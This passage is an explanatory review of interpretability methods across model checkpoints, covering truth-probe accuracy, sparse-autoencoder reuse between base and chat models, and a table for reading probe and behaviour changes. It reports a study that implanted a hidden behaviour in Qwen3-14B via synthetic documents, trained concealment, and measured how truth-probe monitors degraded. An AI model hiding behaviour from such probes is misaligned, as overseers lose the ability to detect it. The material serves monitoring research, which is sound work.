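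A fixed probe's score may also fall because the model has really changed. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on invented documents meant to give it a hidden behaviour. They used truth probes from the unmodified model to separate statements about real and fictional things. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when they fine-tuned the post-trained model directly, but only to 0.75 when they trained the base model and added the weight changes to the post-trained one. After further training taught the models to conceal the behaviour, the figures were 0.75 and 0.83 respectively. In the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the probes stayed between 0.80 and 0.83, close to the original 0.84.

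We can't attribute the whole fall in Qwen to an outdated probe, because the model's beliefs may also have changed. The directly fine-tuned model gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53 percent chance of being real, up from 3 percent. If its beliefs did change in this way, even a good truth probe should separate fact from fiction less well. A new probe trained on labels for "real" and "fictional" could hide the change by finding some other difference between the two groups.

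Tsatsos describes a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues of whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model can be reused on the chat model. They replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. For Mistral-7B, the base SAE preserved 98.85 percent, compared with 99.01 percent for an SAE trained on the chat model. For an early Gemma model, however, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

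More recent work by Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs from base models reconstructed chat-model activations 7 to 8 percent worse in several model families. The base-model features were still relevant but activated in different patterns. A description written for a feature in the base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model, even when the reconstruction is good.

### A guide to reading checkpoints

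These studies suggest tracking four measurements together: a fixed probe, a refitted probe, the model's behaviour, and a causal test of how much the answer changes when a researcher alters the property in the activations. The alteration should be about as large as the differences between ordinary inputs, because a large enough alteration can produce refusals along many directions that the model doesn't normally use.

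The comparison is fair only if the texts, template, token and layer stay the same. Checkpoints should also be close enough together to show when a change happened. In the OLMo truth probes, for example, most of the gain came during SFT. Distinguishing small changes from chance requires repeated training runs. A comparison of circuit sizes should cover several levels of faithfulness, because the choice of level can reverse the result.

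The following table is an inference from the studies, none of which tested every pattern in it. "Steady" means that the measurement changed by no more than it varies between repeated runs.

| Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Behaviour | Causal test | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Same effect | Nothing suggests a change in how the model uses this property. The alarm threshold still needs a separate check. |
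| Falls | Steady | Steady | Same effect | The probe is out of date. The model is no harder to explain, and fewer alarms don't mean safer behaviour. |
| Steady | Rises | Steady | Same effect | The property is easier to decode, but the model doesn't rely on it more. |
| Steady or falls | Steady | Changes | Weaker effect | The model still represents the property but relies on it less. |
| Steady | Steady | Changes | Same effect | The cause probably lies elsewhere, such as in another property or in the threshold for the answer. |
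| Falls | Falls | Changes | Little or no effect | The property may be gone from this layer. Nonlinear probes, other layers and a check for general damage should come next. |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Little or no effect | The model may use the property in a form or place that these probes miss, or may never have needed it for this behaviour. |
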